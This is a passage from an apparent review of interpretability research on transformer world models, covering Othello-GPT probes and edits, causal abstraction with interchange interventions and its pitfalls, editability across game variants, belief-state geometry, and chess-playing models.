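The neurons are therefore fairly specific to their patterns, but in about two-thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that their analysis misses other mechanisms. Some of these may handle long lines, since a decision tree limited to four tests can't check a pattern of five squares.

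### Moves before boards

From about move 30, the legal moves are sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the network doesn't always complete the board before computing the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found this by comparing the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the logit lens gave only legal moves. The reversals became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained under looser standards, when the probes had to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

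Late in the game, a larger share of the empty squares are legal, so the model may be able to use a cruder test, such as whether an empty square has certain neighbours. Hazineh and colleagues also suggest that it may rely on surface statistics at this stage. But edits to the model's internal board still change its predictions as intended, so any shortcut must operate alongside the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that early layers might make a rough guess at the legal moves, which later layers refine using the board. The probes also become less accurate towards the end, and it isn't clear whether a shortcut makes a perfect board unnecessary or makes up for the model's failure to keep track of it.

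### Is a bag of rules a world model?

Othello-GPT's errors give some reason to see its "bag of heuristics" as the opposite of a world model. A program that applied the rules of Othello correctly would never play an illegal move, but when Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by sampling from the model's predictions, 115 contained at least one. Lin and colleagues suggest that the errors could come from rare positions that the model's heuristics handle badly. They also think the model may be so large for this game that it can memorise special cases, which a smaller one could not. Another commenter compares it to a network that has not yet grokked its task, and suggests that a narrower network trained on less data might find the underlying algorithm.

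When interpretability researchers say that a network has a world model, they mean that it represents the state of the world and uses that representation, however it computes it. Nanda describes many early circuits that together compute one board, which many later circuits then use. Singh and colleagues found some support for a single shared board. After the sixth layer, they deleted the directions that a linear probe used for each square and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is no better than chance, so there was apparently no second linear copy of the board at that point.

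The local rules may also differ less from an algorithm than they seem to. One commenter on Lin and colleagues' post observes that an ordinary program for finding legal moves, once compiled, also performs a long series of local checks. If a machine did all of them at once, someone looking at one check at a time would see no algorithm. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of checks. A transformer has to check every square separately, so a list of local rules may be close to the best it can do with eight layers.

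By that standard, "heuristic" is a poor name for checking all 1,036 patterns, because a network that did so would apply the rule for legal moves exactly, even if in a long form. Neuron 421 is a heuristic, because it ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4 and so sometimes shifts the network's record of the board in the wrong direction. Freeborn credits Othello-GPT with an internal model of the game's rules as well as the board. There is strong evidence that the network models the board, but only weak evidence that it has anything like a general rule for flipping discs.

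### Detecting illegal moves

Cao and colleagues looked for the rules by testing whether the model's activations differ after an illegal move. They distinguish three kinds of violation: moving to an occupied square, moving to an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. They gave the model the same partial game followed by either the real next move or an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the activations after the sixth layer. A probe that separated legal from illegal moves had an AUROC of 0.94. A probe that also classified the kind of violation was right 77.6% of the time and did worst on moves to occupied squares, although those are the easiest violations to define.

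These probes learned from labelled examples. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. If $z_t$ is the activation vector at move $t$, they measure how far it is from the previous one and compare that distance with its average $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at the same stage of legal games:

$$g_t = -\frac{\lVert z_t - z_{t-1}\rVert - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

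A high value means an unusually short step. To score a move, the detector averages $g$ over that move and the next three, subtracts the average over the four moves before it, and multiplies the difference by a constant. Illegal moves tended to score higher than legal moves substituted at the same point in the same game, with an AUROC of 0.68. The detector did better on moves that trapped no opposing discs (0.76) than on moves to occupied squares (0.60). Measuring the steps between a sparse autoencoder's feature strengths instead raised the overall AUROC to 0.75 for the best of eight designs.

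The original detector performed well above chance but was not very useful for flagging illegal moves. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, it flagged 66% of illegal moves and about a third of legal ones. A step could be short because the network had few discs to update after the move, though this would not explain why moves onto occupied squares are harder to detect.

All of this evidence is correlational, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge for step length. The probes show that legality can be decoded from the activations, and the detector shows that legality correlates with a change in them, but neither shows that the model uses a representation of legality to choose its moves. Cao and colleagues suggest that future work test this directly by pushing the activations towards one kind of violation and checking whether the model then makes that kind of illegal move.

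## When does a network count as carrying out a proposed algorithm?

The rival accounts of how Othello-GPT detects flipped discs are claims about which algorithm the network carries out, but the researchers who tested them had no shared standard for what counts as a match. Causal abstraction is the most developed attempt to supply one. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out that every weight and activation in a network is available, but it is hard to know when a much simpler description, with a few meaningful variables, is faithful to those low-level facts. They require interventions on the network to have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

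### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that receives three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $a+b$ and then adds $c$.

1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one. Here the rules are $S = a+b$ and $\text{output} = S + c$.
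2. Map each variable to a part of the network. Suppose the hypothesis is that neuron $h_1$ holds $S$ and neuron $h_2$ holds $c$.
3. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save the source value of $h_1$.
4. Run the base input again, but replace $h_1$ with the saved value. This swap is an interchange intervention.
5. Make the same change in the causal model and compare the two outputs.

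If the hypothesis is right, $h_1$ is 3 in the base run and 9 in the source run. Setting $S$ to 9 in the causal model while $c$ stays at 3 gives 12, so the network should also output 12 after the swap. Without the swap, the answer is 6 for the base input and 15 for the source. The swap is ordinary activation patching, but here the algorithm predicts the exact output for every pair of inputs.

One successful swap proves little. A neuron that held $b+c$ would also give 12 here, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. A less regular source input separates the possibilities:

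| What the neuron holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 12 | 14 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 17 |
| $a+c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $a$ | 9 | 9 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. If $N_{s \to b}$ is the network's output on base $b$ after a swap from source $s$, and $A_{s \to b}$ is the algorithm's, then over a set $D$ of pairs

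$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[N_{s \to b} = A_{s \to b}\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Three digits give a million ordered pairs. A neuron that holds $a+b$ scores 100% on them, and one that holds $b+c$ scores 6.7%. On a task with only two possible answers, a useless location can score about 50%, so an IIA of 80% means much less there than it would for addition.

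The general definition replaces "the same output" with agreement on every variable. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network $L$ into states of the algorithm $H$, and let $\omega$ translate interventions. The algorithm abstracts the network if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every permitted intervention $i$. In the simplest version, each variable gets its own group of neurons, and the description ignores any neurons left over.

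In 2021 Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judged the logical relation between two sentences, on examples with several quantifiers and negations. A BERT model got 88% of a hard test set right, and an older kind of network got 46%. Swaps showed that BERT partly followed a tree-shaped algorithm that works out the relation phrase by phrase, but revealed no such structure in the older network.

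### Learning what to swap

Single neurons rarely hold a variable so neatly. Suppose the adding network instead stores

$$h_1 = 0.6S - 0.8c, \qquad h_2 = 0.8S + 0.6c,$$

and outputs $-0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2$, which equals $S+c$. With the same inputs as before, swapping $h_1$ gives 5.76 and swapping $h_2$ gives 15.24. Neither is 12, although the network does use $S$. Swapping only the projection on the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives exactly 12.

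*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for such directions automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions $k$. For each pair of base and source inputs, a rotation $R$ converts both activation vectors into new coordinates, the source's first $k$ coordinates replace the base's, and the inverse rotation converts the result back into an activation. The network then runs onward from that activation. Gradient descent adjusts only $R$, to make the final output match the algorithm's prediction. The IIA is measured on held-out pairs.

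The method has found variables that a search over neurons missed. In hierarchical equality, a task from psychology, the input is two pairs of items, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recall that no grouping of a trained network's neurons revealed this algorithm, but a rotation of its activations did.

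DAS is also more likely to give a false positive than a test of a location chosen in advance. It searches a high-dimensional space for any subspace that produces the desired outputs, which is how Makelov and colleagues found their illusory subspaces. Using only rotations limits the search. A more flexible map can find variables that the network stores nonlinearly, but it can also compute part of the algorithm itself, as an MLP probe can.

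### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- There are at most as many possible inputs as whole numbers, which is true of text.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
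- The network has enough neurons, in the right order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, for *any* algorithm that solves the task, some invertible map matches the network to it perfectly. The adding network shows roughly why. Suppose it computes $b+c$ first. Its activations still identify the input, so a complicated enough map, in effect an enormous lookup table, can rearrange them into coordinates for $a+b$, $c$ and whatever else is needed to keep inputs apart. After a swap, the coordinates are $a+b=9$ and $c=3$. The inverse map only has to send this combination to some activation from which the network outputs 12, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists.

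The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They repeated the DAS experiments on hierarchical equality with an invertible neural network in place of the rotation. With rotations, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the two comparisons are easiest to manipulate earlier. With the more flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. Even when the network had random weights, the best maps achieved an IIA above 80%.

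The results for language models were more extreme. The task was the familiar choice between two names, and the proposed algorithm had a single intermediate variable, recording the order in which the names recurred. Only the two largest Pythia models tested had learned the task, yet flexible maps reached near-perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. On the largest model, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map reached near-perfect IIA throughout training, although the model began to succeed at the task only around step 3,000.

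These random models don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption, so the experiments cover a case the proof doesn't. A network that can't do the task can't be carrying out an algorithm for it, so the map must have supplied the computation. In practice, even flexible maps can fail. IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map for a third algorithm, which only copies the first item in hierarchical equality. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity, since the item seemed to be present in the activations.

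Linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, while unrestricted maps find variables that it doesn't use. Research on probes faced the same trade-off, and Sutter and colleagues think that field never resolved it.

### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. Some evidence supports this restriction, but it would miss what certain small recurrent networks learn. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training at about the same rate as the model's accuracy, as expected if the maps were tracking something the model had learned. Geiger, Harding and Icard also knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable nonlinearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables this way, using a vector's direction for the symbol and its length for the position.

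Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that steers the output. Here is a version with numbers. A model predicts "are" if a number $n$ is positive and "is" if it is negative. A second number, $g$, is $-1$ for a masculine subject and $+1$ for a feminine one, but no later layer reads it. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so $(n, g)$ is $(-1,-1)$ for one and $(-1,1)$ for the other. Now use the invertible linear map

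$$(n, g) \mapsto (g,\; n-g).$$

"The man" becomes $(-1, 0)$ and "the woman" becomes $(1, -2)$. Swapping the first coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" gives $(1, 0)$, which translates back to $n = 1$ and $g = 1$. The model now predicts "are". By this test, the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, which is absurd. A rotation can raise $n$ only to 0 in this example, so the result depends on the stretching that a general linear map allows. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the inputs form sufficiently tight and well-separated groups, and prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They regard the subspace illusion as a special case.

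Sutter and colleagues produced the same absurd result in a real model, Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two dimensions. They also tested the hypothesis, which researchers take seriously, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for whether to carry a one. If it does, inserting "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They couldn't find this variable with rotations alone, but they could with the slightly more flexible map. When they moved activations around the map's two dimensions, carrying and non-carrying inputs separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the perpendicular one. The two directions were not perpendicular for a genuine feature, whether the subject is singular or plural.

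Deleting the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs left it at 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points. Other components could have compensated, so this alone doesn't prove that the model ignores the two dimensions. The same kind of map could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which is more telling. If an intervention supports an implausible algorithm as readily as a plausible one, its success is poor evidence for the plausible one. The model could still represent a carry variable in some other way.

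### Requiring the match to generalise

Geiger, Harding and Icard compare Sutter and colleagues' 2025 theorem to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. They argued that almost any object carries out almost any computation if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. The usual reply was to require that the mapping preserve causes and effects, but the theorem shows that this requirement is not enough.

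They are nevertheless willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map exists, because the map gives control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Researchers usually want to explain more than the inputs they have already tested. A child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm above should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, if the child can tell up from down. A good account of a network should make predictions of this kind. They cite a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate variables inside language models, then used those variables to predict whether the models would get variants of the task right. One task was to judge whether a price was between two numbers, and the variants changed the currency.

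This requirement rules out the lookup tables. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. The test must use more than new samples of the same kind, since the flexible maps passed that test even on random networks. The requirement is less useful against parasite features, because both of the joined directions are real and the combination worked on held-out sentences. Detecting parasite features requires testing whether the network itself connects the two directions.

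### How many explanations fit?

Even with a sensible map, several explanations may pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". A mechanistic explanation should identify which of these the network uses, and where.

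One study first searched for circuits and then interpreted them. It found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed. On average, there were 535.8 ways to label a circuit's neurons with logical operations that were consistent with the activations, or 45,543 across all the circuits. The study then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be implemented. It found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including at least one for each algorithm.

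As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

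These totals overstate the practical problem somewhat. Two circuits count as different if they differ by one connection, and a circuit only has to give the right answers to pass, which is a weaker test than Wang and colleagues' completeness. XOR also offers few chances to tell explanations apart. Ignoring noise, it has four possible inputs and so 16 pairs to swap, compared with a million for the adding network. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell as operations were added, up to four. A model that uses the same components for many tasks may therefore have fewer competing explanations, though nobody has shown that the problem disappears in large models.

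Choosing the simplest explanation would not have left only one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that the map between a given network and a given algorithm is not unique, and according to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities and make the same predictions, and someone who only wants to control a model may not mind having 159 ways to do it. But claiming that the network computes "A or B" at a particular neuron implies that the other explanations are wrong, which the swaps don't establish.

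### Stating the question and the assumptions

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence and stated assumptions are enough to determine it. Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to adopt this vocabulary. They say a paper should specify its estimand, meaning the exact quantity that would answer its question, and the interventions that define that quantity. It should also specify the equivalence class, the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. The XOR network has thousands of such explanations.

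To classify the questions, they use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to the adding network, it has three levels:

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do two things vary together? | Does $h_1$ correlate with $a+b$? |
| Intervention | Does changing one change the other? | Does replacing $h_1$ change the output, on average? |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened in this very case? | For (1, 2, 3), would the output have been 12 if $h_1$ had been 9? |

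Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. An activation may correlate with a model's refusals only because an earlier layer influences both. Joshi and colleagues find that papers often overreach in this way. For example, researchers may present a sparse autoencoder's features as the model's own concepts when the evidence shows only that they reconstruct activations with few active features.

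They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for the question about $h_1$, because a researcher can rerun the same input with the neuron set to 9, but it is a fair warning about claims stated in terms of concepts. To find out what a model would have done if it had represented a request as harmful, a researcher needs an edit that changes only whether the model represents the request that way. If harmfulness and topic always changed together in the data, no analysis of that data could produce such an edit.

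Lin and Liu propose a publication rule to address the same concern. Authors who make a causal claim should say so in the abstract, name the strategy that justifies it, list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For causal abstraction, the assumptions include that the match between network and algorithm holds under intervention and that the search found a real alignment rather than a statistical accident. The rule is modeled on econometrics, where authors are expected to explain at the start why their data can support a causal conclusion.

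Besides the missing sections on assumptions, their audit of ten papers found that eight abstracts only implied causal claims and two stated them explicitly without giving a basis. Six papers discussed some assumptions in passing. By the auditors' standard, none included a test that could have refuted its causal claim, though three partly examined how sensitive their results were. Only Makelov et al. and Canby et al. clearly distinguished a good score from a justified causal claim, and both papers were about how such scores mislead.

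The audit is suggestive at best. One person coded the ten papers, and it contains factual errors, such as placing the features from Anthropic's 2023 dictionary in GPT-2 when they came from a one-layer model. In the larger audit of 30 papers, the two coders agreed on whether the authors had disclosed assumptions in only 57% of cases, which is little better than chance given how often each answer occurred. Lin and Liu reply that unclear disclosure is itself a reason for a standard format.

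Listing assumptions would take little effort, so it could easily become a ritual. Authors also can't list a problem that nobody has thought of, and few would have written "this patch activates no dormant pathway" before Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch could activate one. Requiring authors to test an assumption would change more. Anyone who reported a carry variable in Llama based on its IIA would have to check whether the model needs those two dimensions for addition, and would find that it adds almost as well without them. Lin and Liu don't expect disclosure to end disputes, since it hasn't in econometrics, but it would give critics a specific assumption to challenge before other researchers build on the result.

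## How much do the results depend on the game?

Othello may be an unusually favourable place to look for a world model. Published work on other games can't show whether it is, because those studies also used different models, training data and tests. Brodjian and colleagues removed these differences by training the same eight-layer transformer on four versions of Othello and several versions of a simple moving scene, then running the same probes and edits on every model. They wanted to know when a model's state is editable, meaning that a change to the activations produces the next prediction that the same change to the true state would produce.

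### Three editors and two scores

In the Othello models, each edit changes the owner of one disc after 20 moves. Let $h$ be the activation vector at the latest move, $s^*$ the target board and $Wh + b$ the reading of a linear probe. Three editors turn $h$ into an edited vector $h^*$:

- *Pseudoinverse injection* makes the smallest change that moves the linear probe's reading to the target, $h^* = h + \alpha W^+(s^* - Wh - b)$. Here $W^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, and $\alpha = 1$ matches the target exactly.
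- *Gradient steering* is the original Othello method, which adjusts the activations step by step with an MLP probe and repeats this at later layers.
- The *inverse map* doesn't use a probe. It is a small network $g$, trained on ordinary games to predict the activations from the board, and the edit replaces the whole vector with $h^* = g(s^*)$.

The inverse map can work even if no single direction controls a disc. Its success is also weaker evidence, because it shows only that the later layers can correctly process activations constructed from a board, which they could do even if the network doesn't store a board in its activations.

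The first score, the Edit Index, covers only the squares whose legality the edit should change. If $d_{\text{new}}$ is the distance between the edited prediction and the correct one for the new board, and $d_{\text{old}}$ is its distance from the correct one for the old board, then

$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}.$$

The index runs from −1 for the old board to +1 for the new one. For example, distances of 0.18 from the old board and 0.02 from the new one give an index of 0.8.

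An edit could do well on those squares and ruin the rest of the prediction, so the second score, Edit Fidelity, covers the whole output. It is the share of the prediction's error relative to the new board that the edit removes. An edit that leaves the error unchanged scores 0, and one that increases it scores below 0. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if its index is at least 0.4 and its fidelity at least 0.25.

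### Simpler rules, less editable boards

The changes to the rules are small. One version lets players move to any empty square next to one of their own discs, including diagonally. Trapped discs still flip, but only 0.27 flip per move on average, compared with 2.2 in the standard game. The other two versions have no flipping, one with the same placement rule and one with Othello's.

In the table, probe skill is the share of errors that a linear probe removes compared with always guessing each square's most common state. The last three columns give the Edit Index, which was between −0.93 and −0.98 before any edit.

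| Rules | Skill on raw moves | Skill on the model | Pseudoinverse | Gradient | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent, with flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The games whose boards are easiest to decode are the hardest to edit. (The +0.35 is shaky, since it varied a good deal when they retrained the model from other random starting values.)

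The last row is the extreme case, in which discs never flip. The four starting discs form a small checkerboard. Black's first move has to trap one white disc between the new disc and a black one already on the board, so the new disc lands two squares from that black disc and continues the pattern. Without flips, every later move continues it too, so a disc's colour depends only on its square. A probe that can tell which squares are full therefore gets the whole board right, even on a network with random weights. The training data doesn't show what should happen if a disc had the other colour, so the model doesn't need to represent colour separately from position. Every edit fails, even though the model predicts moves almost as well as is theoretically possible.

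Adjacent placement without flips is more puzzling, because its legal moves do depend on the colours. Without flips, the number of moves fixes how many discs each player has, so changing one disc's colour gives a board that no game can reach. That alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because an inverse map that Brodjian and colleagues trained only on positions after 20 moves edited these impossible boards with an index of +0.86. The same map worked after 18 or 22 moves but failed after 19 or 21, when the other player was about to move. The activations evidently contain the colour information, but no single map the team tried could edit it at every stage of the game.

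A more likely explanation is that flips make it useful for the model to compute a summary of the board. Working out who owns a disc takes several layers when discs can flip, but without flips an attention head can find the owner by looking back at the move that placed the disc. One result from the no-flip game fits this explanation: applying the edit at that earlier move as well as at the latest one raised the inverse map's index to +0.40. The two probe-based editors still failed, however.

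The standard model seems to build such a summary. Preventing the last two layers from attending to earlier moves raised its loss by only 0.013 nats, but starting the block at the fifth layer or earlier raised it by more than 0.258 nats. By about the fifth layer, the model has collected the information it uses from the history, and an edit to that summary affects everything computed from it.

### A world of moving discs

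Rayworld, the moving scene, is closer to video. Two discs move at constant speed across a flat area in front of a fixed observer. The model receives each frame as a row of 128 brightness values, one per ray of vision, and predicts the next frame. The true state is the discs' positions and velocities, and an edit changes the position of one disc.

A linear probe recovered this state with a skill of 0.872 and an MLP probe with 0.973, though the MLP probe scored 0.945 on an untrained network. Steering with the probes failed, with indices of −0.10 and −0.16, even when the linear probe's output after the edit was exactly the desired position. Steering with the inverse map reached an index of +0.59. In a variant where the discs had smoothly shaded edges, training raised the linear probe's skill from 0.615 to 0.962, so the model had clearly learned to make position readable, but steering along the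 probe's directions still failed.

Brodjian and colleagues passed each layer's activations through the output layer, much as the logit lens does, and found a rough version of the next frame by the third layer and most of it by the fifth. The model seems to predict the next frame by shifting recent frames along and gradually refining the picture, without computing the discs' two-dimensional positions. The inverse map probably succeeds by writing in a partly finished picture of that frame.

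Steering improved when the probes' labels sorted discs into a limited number of categories by how they appear in the frame, rather than giving their positions. With only 5 rays, the two probe-based editors reached +0.51 and +0.60 with these labels, compared with +0.14 and −0.10 with exact positions. As with "mine" and "yours", part of the problem was the researchers' choice of variables. But dividing the area into an even grid also helped a model with 8 rays, so some of the gain came simply from using categories.

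Some models of visual worlds can be steered, at least partly. Zhang (2026) found that shifting the activations of two models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong along probe directions changed their predictions in a correlated way. This is a weaker result than a high Edit Index, which requires the new prediction to be close to the correct one.

### The least a predictor has to remember

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of physics, offers a way to say what a model needs to represent. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. In a world that also receives inputs from outside, such as a camera's position, this has to hold for every possible series of future inputs. Writing $o$ for future observations and $u$ for future inputs,

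$$x \sim x' \iff P(o \mid x, u) = P(o \mid x', u) \ \text{ for all } u.$$

The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that keeps everything useful for prediction. For the lamp, the million histories of twenty tokens fall into two causal states, on and off. In Othello without flips, the occupied squares and the player to move are enough for prediction, so the causal state leaves out the colours. In Rayworld, two positions that would light the same rays now and in every later frame belong to the same causal state, although they are different in the simulator.

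Training a model only to predict doesn't reward it for keeping distinctions that the causal state discards. Making more distinctions matter for prediction should therefore make the model's state more like the simulator's. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by rendering each Rayworld frame from a new viewpoint. After reading a frame, the model received the next viewpoint and had to predict the frame from there using only activations it had computed before the viewpoint arrived, so those activations had to work for any viewpoint. With 8 rays, the index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for pseudoinverse injection and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering.

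Two comparisons support their explanation. When the model could look back at the whole history after receiving the viewpoint, the indices fell to −0.79 and −0.61. Steering didn't improve when the model saw the scene from five fixed viewpoints at once, which makes the discs' positions easier to infer but doesn't require the model to prepare for an unknown view. With 128 rays, the benefit was smaller and neither editor reached the threshold for success.

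Causal states determine what information a predictor needs, but not where or in what form a network stores it. Colours matter for predicting moves in the adjacent game without flips, so they belong to its causal state, yet steering fails there too. A transformer can reread its input at every step, so it may never need to gather this information in one place. Rereading also undoes edits. In one Rayworld test, a single edit had an index of +0.61 on the next frame and −0.63 on the one after, because the original frames were still in the input.

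### When the state is uncertain

Unlike Othello, many processes leave an observer uncertain about the state, and the best summary is then a probability for each possible state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such *belief states* in models trained on hidden Markov processes, which move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token at each step. Suppose $\eta$ lists the current probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ gives the chance of each change of state together with emitting token $x$. After seeing $x$, an ideal observer's belief becomes

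$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where multiplying by the column of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, adds up the entries, so that dividing makes the probabilities sum to 1.

One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the model's final residual stream reproduced this fractal. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the same procedure put every point in the middle of the triangle, so it does not produce the fractal from arbitrary data.

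The second process tested whether the model keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. It emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer gives 0 and 1 equal odds before either random bit, but expects different continuations in the two cases. In the model, the distances between activations matched those between beliefs well ($R^2 = 0.95$) and those between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). The beliefs were spread across several layers and could not be recovered from the last one alone. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the same geometry appears in recurrent networks.

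These results all come from decoding, but *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) edited the same Mess3 model and found that the way a probe is fitted can determine whether the edits work. An ordinary least-squares probe decoded the beliefs almost perfectly (a mean squared error of 0.00009), but edits along its directions failed, with an error of 0.214 in the resulting predictions. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, decoded the beliefs less accurately (0.004), but edits along its directions worked, with a prediction error of 0.002. This was nearly as good as editing along directions that distributed alignment search had learned specifically for intervention.

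The reason is fairly simple. Along a direction in which the activations have variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $c$ with the target, a probe fitted to $n$ examples has weight

$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Take one direction with a variance of 5 and a covariance of 1, and another with a variance of $10^{-8}$ and a covariance of $10^{-6}$. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.2 and 100, so a direction along which the network hardly varies dominates the probe. With $\lambda/n = 0.001$, the second weight falls to 0.001 and the first barely changes. In the real model, the variance along the least-squares directions was about $10^{-8}$.

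The same problem may have affected Rayworld, where Brodjian and colleagues also fitted their position probes by least squares, apparently without a penalty. But they also tried steering along the direction in which the average activations shift as a disc moves, which should be close to the direction a very strong penalty would give, and the best index was still only −0.02. Gradient steering, which uses a different kind of probe, failed as well. The choice of penalty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure, though a moderate penalty might have improved the scores.

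The results also depend on how clearly the tokens reveal the hidden state. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on processes whose four hidden states always followed the same rules, and varied how much each token revealed about the current state. It grouped activations into four clusters, one per state, and replaced an activation with one from the same cluster or a different one. Replacements from a different cluster changed the output more than those from the same cluster, by 0.227 nats when the tokens were informative, 0.072 at the middle setting and 0.002 when they revealed little. Part of this decline is expected, because if every state emits nearly the same tokens, even a perfect edit should barely change the prediction. At every setting, linear probes recovered beliefs about the hidden state about as well from untrained networks as from trained ones,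 so decodability was again little evidence of what training had added.

The evidence from poker is more preliminary. Kamel and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style model on over two million simulated hands. An MLP probe identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, and a linear probe with about 80%. Another probe's estimates of the player's chance of winning had a correlation of 0.59 with simulated odds. Both kinds of information were clearest in the earliest layers, so the MLP probes may have computed some of it themselves from the cards. The study had few examples of rare hands and did not edit the model's activations.

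### Chess

Predicting legal moves in chess, as in Othello, requires knowing the state of the board, which is awkward to work out from the list of moves. Most work on Othello used random games, and edits to the internal board of a model trained on human games had worked poorly, so it was unclear whether such edits work only in models trained on artificial data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human Othello dataset was too small, and trained models on 16 million human chess games. The models process each game one character at a time, and the larger one, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

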